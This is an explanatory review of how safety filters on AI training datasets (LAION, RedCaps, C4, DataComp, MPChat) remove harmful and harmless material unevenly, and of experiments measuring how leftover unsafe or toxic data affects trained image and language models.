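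Auditing is also unpleasant, even when the material is legal. Birhane and colleagues and the people who helped them suffered nausea and headaches while examining LAION-400M. They worked alone and away from their offices so that coworkers wouldn't see the pictures. Birhane and colleagues add that researchers who publish such audits attract disproportionate criticism, which discourages others from trying.

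Outsiders could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and the findings led to bad publicity and the dataset's withdrawal. A company that keeps its data secret avoids both. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but he could not check.

Finally, datasets made of links lose images over time. When Kireev and colleagues tried to download CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images, in September 2024, they could get only about 68% of it. An auditor who starts late can't examine the missing third, but a company that downloaded everything in the first year may still be training on it. Publishing a hash of every image at the time of collection would let auditors check even missing images against lists of known harmful ones. LAION's cleanup used hashes the organization had computed earlier to stop anyone from slipping altered images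 into the dataset.

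## What harmless material do the filters remove?

Because harmful images are rare, strict filters remove mostly harmless material. They remove more of it when it relates to some groups than to others, because they react to cues associated with particular people, such as a woman's face or the word "lesbian".

If a source contains more pornography of women than of men, even a perfect filter will remove more pictures of women, so an uneven loss isn't always a mistake. Telling bias from correct removals requires running the filter on pictures already known to be harmless.

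### Safe pictures of women

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers for false positives. They took about 11,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and a similar number from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. They also used a control set of 11,685 pictures without people. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

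One of the classifiers was the five-category model that RedCaps and MPChat used, and another was LAION's. Both had a threshold of 0.7, which for the five-category model applied only to the "porn" score. The third was the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares each image with 17 NSFW concepts and has its own cut-off. The table gives their false positive rates:

| Classifier | CC3M, women | CC3M, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | No people |
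|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category model | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

On CC3M, LAION's classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men, and the five-category model did so about six times as often. (For the five-category model, the paper prints a control rate of 0.397%, but its own count of 10 flagged images in 11,685 gives 0.09%.)

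Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. Leu and colleagues also made heat maps of the image areas that most affected each score. LAION's classifier relied heavily on women's faces, and in one picture it focused on a woman's face even though the man beside her was much more exposed. Stable Diffusion's filter also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

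Some of the flags may have been reasonable. A few of the pictures have a more sexually explicit tone, according to the paper, and CC3M came from the open web with fewer checks than MSCOCO. That could explain part of the 18.5%, but LAION's classifier also flagged women six times as often as men on MSCOCO.

The findings on age and skin tone are less certain. Only the CC3M pictures had age labels. The five-category model and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged children under 15 most often, at 1.1% and 9.1%, while LAION's classifier flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often, at 12.3%. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. The set had only 745 pictures of children, so 1.1% is eight images. Losing these images wouldn't matter to a builder who followed Thiel's suggestion and removed every picture of a child.

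All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. But there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and the five-category model's rate for darker-skinned people on CC3M comes from a single flagged image. The comparison also doesn't adjust for gender or age.

Leu and colleagues could not measure how many NSFW images the classifiers missed, because they had no reliable labelled collection of such images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Their results don't show which classifier is best, since one that never flagged anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

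A large difference in false positive rates doesn't always change a dataset much. If women appear in a share w of the pictures, and the filter removes a share f₁ of the pictures of women and f₂ of the pictures of men, then:

women's share afterwards = w(1 − f₁) / (w(1 − f₁) + (1 − w)(1 − f₂))

Women made up 36.3% of the CC3M sample. LAION's classifier would reduce that share to 31.9%, but the five-category model would reduce it only to 36.1%, because it removes few pictures of anyone. RedCaps's threshold of 0.9 is higher than the one tested, so its effect should be even smaller. MPChat's threshold of 0.031 could have a much larger effect, but nobody has published the model's false positive rates by gender at that threshold.

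### How OpenAI corrected DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a company account from 2022, describes the same problem in a much larger collection. OpenAI trained the image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and used its own classifiers to remove sexual and violent ones.

OpenAI started with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep in each category. To reduce the classifiers' false alarms, it then had people label images that a very strict version had flagged. To find misses, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, identified harmful images that they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the rest of the collection.

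OpenAI set strict filter thresholds, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new with more data later than to make it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent. The drop for "man" was about the same as for the dataset as a whole. OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in more sexualised settings, and the classifiers may have been biased. It didn't measure how much each contributed.

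To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights in training. It first trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight for an image is:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the picture counts four times as much as one with a weight of 1. Such a picture belongs to a type that the filter made rarer.

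OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures, the remaining dataset is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. The formula gives each dog picture a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and each cat picture a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog picture then counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original balance.

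The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it could no longer recognise the broader types of image that had become rarer, so OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting can't bring back what the filter deleted. If the filter removed every picture of breastfeeding, for example, no weight on the remaining pictures of women would teach a model what breastfeeding looks like. Reweighting also requires the unfiltered data, so someone who downloads only a filtered dataset can't calculate the weights.

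OpenAI later made its broad sexual and violent filters less strict and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, though the card gives no figures for either effect. OpenAI could keep more borderline pictures in training partly because it also checks users' prompts and the finished images, whereas the builder of a public dataset can't control how others use it after release.

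### What the word list removed from C4

For text, the best evidence comes from C4, a collection of web pages filtered with the same Shutterstock word list as RedCaps. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used software to sort 100,000 of the documents that the list had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of documents may still have been offensive.

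Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these harmless documents were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most removals in the sample therefore had some justification, but the list also deleted a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

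They also used software to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The 42% figure is uncertain. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language checked documents that the same software had assigned to it. They found features of the language in only 23% of the documents to which the software gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Song lyrics were also common, and nearly 15% of the documents in this group overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics before the word list was applied. Lyrics may well contain more listed words than everyday writing, so the removal rate for everyday writing could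 be lower than 42%.

Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to look for grammatical features of African American Language, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Every feature was less frequent after filtering with the list. But the list removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, so some of the removal was useful.

Newer filters that use trained models instead of word lists often have the same bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 that judge language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language.

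Word lists also remove more text about women than about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of men and women each filter would remove. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. But "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, so at least some of the difference comes from pages that the list was meant to catch. Google's Perspective classifier removed nearly equal shares of mentions in all four groups, between 0.11% and 0.13%.

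A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The Shutterstock list flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary text, because the sample contained only flagged sentences. Another list, HateBase, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the bias depends on which words the list contains.

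Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share of wrong removals in an ordinary dataset could be quite different. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions.

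These rates don't apply directly to captions, which are much shorter. The Shutterstock list removed about 7.6% of C4's documents but only about 0.2% of RedCaps's image-caption pairs.

### A quality filter can have the same effect

Filters unrelated to safety can also exclude some groups more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the filter that DataComp uses to check whether a caption matches its picture. This filter runs after DataComp's NSFW filters. It scores each pair with CLIP and keeps the best-matching 30% to improve the training data.

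Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, the highest rate of any language, and material from non-Western websites generally passed less often than material from Western ones.

The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Roughly 25% of the pictures of women and 29% of the pictures of men passed the filter, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. Because the filter discards most of the data, even a small difference in pass rates noticeably changes the gender balance. The filter was especially likely to remove pictures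 of older women, but among people under 20, it passed pictures of girls and women more often than pictures of boys and men.

When Hong and colleagues used CLIP's own representation to group faces by race, the Black group passed the filter most often and the Asian group least often, so the pattern isn't simply one of excluding minorities. Software assigned all of these groups, and it makes mistakes. The differences may also arise because some websites have better image descriptions than others.

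Builders often run NSFW filters and matching filters on the same data, so the harmless material lost to each adds up. A matching filter can also remove explicit material, though it isn't designed to. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions that had passed DataComp's NSFW filters, and only 11 of them also passed the matching filter.

### When is the loss acceptable?

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their word list might remove the language of marginalised groups who have reclaimed slurs. They call this a "pragmatic tradeoff" because RedCaps isn't intended to describe people. To protect privacy, they also removed every image their face detector flagged, although most of these showed masked faces, statues or animals.

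This defence is fairly convincing for the pictures in RedCaps. A bias against women's faces matters little in a dataset that tries to exclude all faces. Most of the lost pictures are also easy to replace, because Reddit users keep posting similar ones, such as photos of dogs and succulents. The NSFW classifier also removes only 0.65% of the pairs.

Filters that remove few images overall can still remove a large share of one kind of picture. The pink and beige images that the classifier wrongly flags could include hairless cats or raw meat as well as people. The word list includes "sex", so a caption asking what sex a kitten is would be removed along with its picture. The RedCaps team could have checked for such losses by comparing the number of images from each of its 350 communities before and after filtering.

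The defence doesn't work for MPChat, a dataset for training chatbots to talk like particular people. Its word-list filter removed whole conversations, so people who swear casually or use reclaimed slurs with friends are probably underrepresented. The dataset is also small, so few similar conversations may remain to make up for the loss.

This argument also weakens when someone uses RedCaps for another purpose. Desai and colleagues ask users not to train models that identify people or make decisions affecting them. But PixelProse combined RedCaps pictures with other web images to make a general-purpose dataset, and a model trained on that mixture will have to describe people.

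A filter can remove a large share of a rare group's documents even when they make up little of the total removed. In C4, according to counts from Deas and colleagues, the word list removed about 30 million documents, including about 166,000 that the software had assigned to African American Language. Those were only 0.6% of everything removed, but 37% of all the documents assigned to that group. Sending them for a second check would have added very little to the work of filtering and could have saved the harmless ones.

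Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web data. They showed that the C4 list was crude but didn't test a replacement, and the results from Deas and colleagues suggest that many replacements would have a similar bias. Leu and colleagues take a milder position on image classifiers. They consider filters necessary and want builders to correct the differences between groups. Those differences can be quick to measure. OpenAI's comparison of caption words before and after filtering took only a few minutes of computing for hundreds of millions of images.

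## Does the material left behind change the trained model?

Unsafe pictures in training data make an image generator more likely to produce unsafe pictures, but mainly when someone asks for them. The best evidence comes from training sets in which 0.6% to 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. No published experiment seems to have tested a rate close to the 20 per million estimated for RedCaps. Some recent experiments suggest that a language model trained on a little toxic text is easier to correct afterwards.

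### Seven versions of one image generator

For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on seven sets of captioned pictures, with the same settings and number of training steps. They changed only the size of the set and its share of unsafe pictures. The pictures were AI-generated and came from three public collections. LlavaGuard, a vision-language filter, labelled 1.2% of them unsafe. The team removed all of these to make a clean set, and duplicated some of them to make sets with higher unsafe shares.

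Each model then drew 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones, which cover nine categories of harm. Many of the prompts came from sites where people share AI-generated pictures, so they partly reflect what real users ask for. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
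|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |

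Cleaning the original training set lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. The effect levels off as unsafe material makes up more of the training data. Raising its share from 5% to 9.6% increased unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point. With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data.

LlavaGuard labelled both the training pictures and the outputs, so its biases could have affected the result. The team therefore checked the outputs with three other classifiers. Their estimates of the clean model's unsafe output rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all three showed the lowest rate for that model among those trained on the large sets, and higher rates as the unsafe share of the training data rose to 1.2% and then 5%.

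Chance in training doesn't explain the result either. The team trained five models on the clean set and five on the original one, changing only the random starting point. The clean models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe outputs, and the others between 21.6% and 22.0%. (In the published grid of results, the first row repeats the first column for both sets. This looks like a copying mistake, so the averages may be slightly off.)

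### Share or number?

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Two of the sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. When these were mixed into 7.94 million pictures, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when they were mixed into one million. At a share of 1.2%, the sets of one million and 7.94 million gave similar results. The set of 100,000 did worse, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

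This is partly because every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, so it saw 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. At a share of 1.2%, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whether the model went through a large set three times or a small one 26 times. A higher share therefore also meant seeing more unsafe pictures. To separate the two effects, the team trained a model on a set with a 0.6% share for twice as long. This doubled the number of unsafe pictures it saw, but its unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. That supports share as the cause, though it is a single training run.

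A larger dataset is therefore neither safer nor more dangerous if the share of unsafe pictures stays the same, even though it contains more of them in total.

The effect also depends on the kind of picture. Nudity and sexual content together fell by about a third, from 7.7% of outputs with the original data to 5.1% with the clean data, but hateful outputs didn't fall at all. A model probably needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a picture can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things. This suggests that nudity filters, the main image filters in RedCaps and MPChat, target a category where filtering helps.

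Filtering did not measurably reduce the quality of generated pictures. FID, which compares their visual features with those of real pictures (lower is better), was 28.1 after training on the clean set and 27.9 after training on the original. Scores for matching the prompt and for human preference also barely differed. But these scores are averages over general prompts, and the filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures, so the results wouldn't show whether a stricter filter had ruined the model's pictures of breastfeeding or surgery.

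### Why a clean dataset still produces unsafe pictures

The clean set was clean only according to LlavaGuard, and at least two of the other three classifiers flagged about 80,000 of its pictures, or 1.0%. Friedrich and colleagues consider that far too few to explain an unsafe output rate of 16.6%. But in their own results, a share of about 1% can add several percentage points to the unsafe output rate, so pictures that LlavaGuard missed could explain some of the remaining unsafe output.

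In a stricter test, the team removed every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the set, and trained a new model. Still, 13.6% of its outputs were unsafe. The four classifiers could all have missed the same kinds of unsafe pictures, but they would need to have missed many to account for all of those outputs.

Training on real photographs led to more unsafe outputs. The team took 1.5 million photographs from MONET, a web dataset whose builders had already run three detectors on it, and removed the 0.94% that LlavaGuard flagged. A model trained on the rest produced 23.1% unsafe outputs. The MONET builders' own search for missed images had found nothing harmful, but LlavaGuard covers much more than pornography, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

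The team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so nobody knows how much filtering helps with real photographs. This seriously limits how well the study applies to RedCaps, which consists of them.

The text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, also affects the result. It had already learned from other data, which the image filter never touched. The team tried three encoders, including SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP whose makers trained it to steer away from unsafe meanings:

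| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, original data | Unsafe outputs, clean data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Switching from the default encoder to SafeCLIP helped more than cleaning the images, and doing both helped most. But safety training can make an encoder worse at other things. *SafeR-CLIP* reports that SafeCLIP's accuracy fell by about 22% when sorting images into categories it hadn't been specifically trained on. In the image generator, picture quality was about the same with SafeCLIP as with ordinary CLIP.

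The remaining unsafe outputs depend partly on chance, because the same prompt can give a safe picture on one try and an unsafe one on the next. The team ran 256 prompts through a clean model 16 times each. Of these prompts, 57% never gave an unsafe picture, 2% gave one every time, and the other 40% or so gave one on some tries, so a user who keeps trying has a better chance of getting one.

Further training can also undo much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained each model a little more on 3,350 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had labeled safe. Unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the clean model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the original one, so the gap shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. They suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general, including when generating unsafe images. Companies usually train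 a model further before release, so the smaller gap may better reflect released models.

### Combining concepts learned separately

An image generator can draw things that it never saw in training. A model that has learned from separate pictures what teapots and moss look like can usually draw a teapot made of moss. Most of the millions of captions it learns from combine familiar words in a new way, so learning what each word contributes to a picture works better than memorising whole scenes.

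The same ability can let a model trained on safe pictures produce unsafe ones. Photographs of kitchen knives and of frightened people are harmless, but together they contain much of what a model needs to draw someone being threatened with a knife. Friedrich and colleagues think this ability is the likeliest source of the unsafe outputs that survive filtering, mainly because their experiments ruled out simpler explanations, but they didn't test it directly.

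Concept filtering tries to stop a model from producing an unwanted kind of picture by removing every training image that shows a concept such a picture must contain. In an early experiment with an image generator, Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people, and then couldn't get the model to draw any. That protects against many harms, but most users want a model that can draw people.

To prevent AI-generated CSAM, child safety organisations have recommended keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, removed NSFW images from its training data in 2022. Its founder gave a similar reason, telling users that the company had to stop people from generating either children or pornography because allowing both was a recipe for disaster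 (Fortune, 2022).

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the removal of images of children from training data, using a harmless stand-in for the illegal material. They conclude that this filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when anyone can download and modify it. Even the best detection method found only 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Removing these images also made the models worse at drawing related things, such as playgrounds and young women.

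The study doesn't show what would happen if a builder removed the sexual images instead. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and a vague concept is harder to filter. But software detects pornography fairly well, and removing it harms a general-purpose model less than removing every image of a child. A builder who can do only one of the two therefore has good reason to remove the pornography, while still checking separately for known illegal images.

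### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion's developers loosened their filter between versions 2.0 and 2.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. For version 2.0, in November 2022, they used only LAION-5B images with an "unsafe" score below 0.1. For version 2.1, they trained 2.0 further with a threshold of 0.98, which excludes only the images the classifier is most certain are unsafe.

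Stability AI loosened the filter's threshold because users had trouble generating people. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the strict filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the data, and that the looser one still removed adult content, with fewer false positives.

Several teams have since measured nudity in the outputs, comparing later versions with version 1.4, whose developers hadn't filtered out nudity. Most used NudeNet and I2P, a set of about 4,700 real user prompts that are unusually likely to produce inappropriate pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested 1.4 and 2.0, while *Selective Amnesia* (2023) and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tested 1.4 and 2.1. Two 2023 papers tested all three versions: *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues,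 and *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, by Brack, Friedrich and colleagues.

| Study | What it measured | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | images with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 | charted by body part |
| *Selective Amnesia* | exposed body parts, including armpits and feet | 809 | | 555 |
| *Subspace Projection* | explicit detections | 376 | | 197 |
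| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | inappropriate share, sexual prompts | 35% | 29% | |
| Brack and colleagues | inappropriate share, sexual prompts | 29% | 23% | 22% |

All five studies found less sexual or offensive material in the filtered versions, but still a lot. The size of the drop depends on what they counted. In *Selective Amnesia*, detections of female breasts fell by about half, from 295 to 154, while detections of armpits fell only from 214 to 191. The studies in the last two rows found smaller drops, partly because they also used Q16, a broader classifier that tends to flag harmless pictures.

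Brack and colleagues found no increase from 2.0 to 2.1, even though the filter had become looser. That fits the evidence that a strict threshold removes mostly harmless pictures, in this case of people. Another possible reason is that the looser phase lasted only 220,000 training steps, after the 1.4 million for version 2.0, so the model may not have learned much from the images that the looser filter let back in.

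The drop between 1.4 and 2.0 may not be due to filtering alone, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder. Retraining the model with only one of these changes would separate their effects, but Gandikota and colleagues report that training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. The controlled experiment in *No Safe Dose* is therefore better evidence, although its training sets had at most nine million pictures.

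### Leftovers of tens per million

The RedCaps estimate of 20 NSFW images per million is a share of 0.002%. The lowest share above zero that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, which is 300 times higher. They fitted a curve to the results from their seven main training sets, where p is the unsafe share in per cent:

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 0.002, the curve predicts an increase of about 0.006 percentage points, or less than one extra unsafe picture in 10,000. A straight line between the results at 0% and 0.6% gives about 0.009 points. Even if RedCaps contained 1,340 NSFW images, the top of the plausible range, the straight line would give only 0.05 points. These are extrapolations, but the true effect would have to be many times larger to be measurable. A team would need to generate more than 200 million pictures with each model to detect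 a difference of 0.009 points reliably, and random differences between training runs would still hide it.

The clean set in the experiment may also have been no cleaner than RedCaps. All three other classifiers flagged 7,122 of its pictures, or about 900 per million. Some of those flags were surely wrong, and they cover more than nudity, but the experiment can't show what happens between zero and 20 per million if the clean set's actual rate is this uncertain.

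RedCaps may still contain other unsafe material, because its estimate covers only NSFW images and its filters didn't check for weapons or violence. LlavaGuard might flag far more than 20 images per million, as it did in MONET. An average is also a poor guide to individual pictures. Image generators sometimes memorise a training picture and reproduce it almost exactly, and one such copy of an intimate photograph is enough to harm the person in it. Possessing illegal images is an offence regardless of their effect on the model.

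### Does some toxic text make correction easier?

With text, the question is whether a model should learn about toxic language before someone teaches it to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models on C4, the filtered collection of web pages, and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, as scored by Google's Perspective, for replies to prompts from ToxiGen:

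| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. But after every kind of correction, the model trained on it was less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference was largest with steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering did little damage to either, so it gives a fairer comparison.

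Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. They represent each concept as a direction, a vector v of length one, and define how entangled concept i is with the others:

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Entanglement is near 0 when a concept's direction in the model is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with more concepts than dimensions, a concept with very little training data was more entangled, and adding data reduced the entanglement. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, steering the model away from toxicity also damages the harmless concept. With more toxic examples, the model can separate the two, so steering does less harm.

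The result has limits. The models had about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and 10% 4chan text is far more than a filter would leave by accident. Correction was easiest with around 10% to 15% 4chan text and became harder above that. The team kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with 4chan text trained on more text overall, and it did not train a comparison model on extra harmless text instead. In a test with prompts designed to break through the model's safeguards, attacks under strong steering succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the other model. With 200 prompts each, that gap could easily be chance.

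Other researchers change harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, added examples of polite refusals, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could avoid writing similar ones. Together with filtering, these changes reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text before training made models much less toxic but their writing slightly worse.

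*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared different times to start adding rewritten pages and refusals to the training text. Before any later safety training, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary use. The best results came from starting with safe text and adding the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of the training. This doesn't show that raw toxic text helps, because the other models learned from explanations and refusals that the safe-only model never saw. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

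Developers still filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing NSFW content from the training text and then training the model separately for safety. This is reasonable for a company that controls both steps, but the builder of a public dataset can't be sure that anyone will do the safety training. Li and colleagues found that without it, models trained on more toxic data were more toxic. A good compromise is to publish a filtered version by default and offer any removed text that is legal separately, with labels, to people who want it for safety training.

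### Models that caption or converse

RedCaps and MPChat are mainly used to train models that write about images but can't generate them, so the evidence from image generators doesn't directly apply. A nude photograph left in the data with a polite caption would probably teach a captioning model little more than how to describe such photographs politely. An insulting caption on an ordinary photograph is more worrying, because the model could learn to insult people in other photographs. For a captioning model, RedCaps' uncounted offensive captions may therefore matter more than its estimated 240 NSFW images.

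Image captioning and image generation models often use the same encoders. *SafeR-CLIP* points out that CLIP is a component of both kinds of system, so unsafe associations in it can reach both. A captioning model trained on a carefully filtered dataset may still start from an encoder trained on a much less filtered one.

Strict filtering can also make a model worse at recognising what it should avoid. Li and colleagues found that models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. A captioning model trained without images of nudity might likewise fail to flag nudity for a moderator, though none of these studies tested that.

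For MPChat, the main risk is in the conversations. The rough earlier estimate suggests that about 600 offensive utterances got past its word list, which would be 1.4% of the total. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch, and the lowest share of toxic text above zero that they tested was 5%. A developer would normally use a dataset as small as MPChat to adapt an existing model, and what that model learned beforehand may matter more than the 600 utterances. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that further training on selected text made a model less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but that it could still produce toxic text when prompted.
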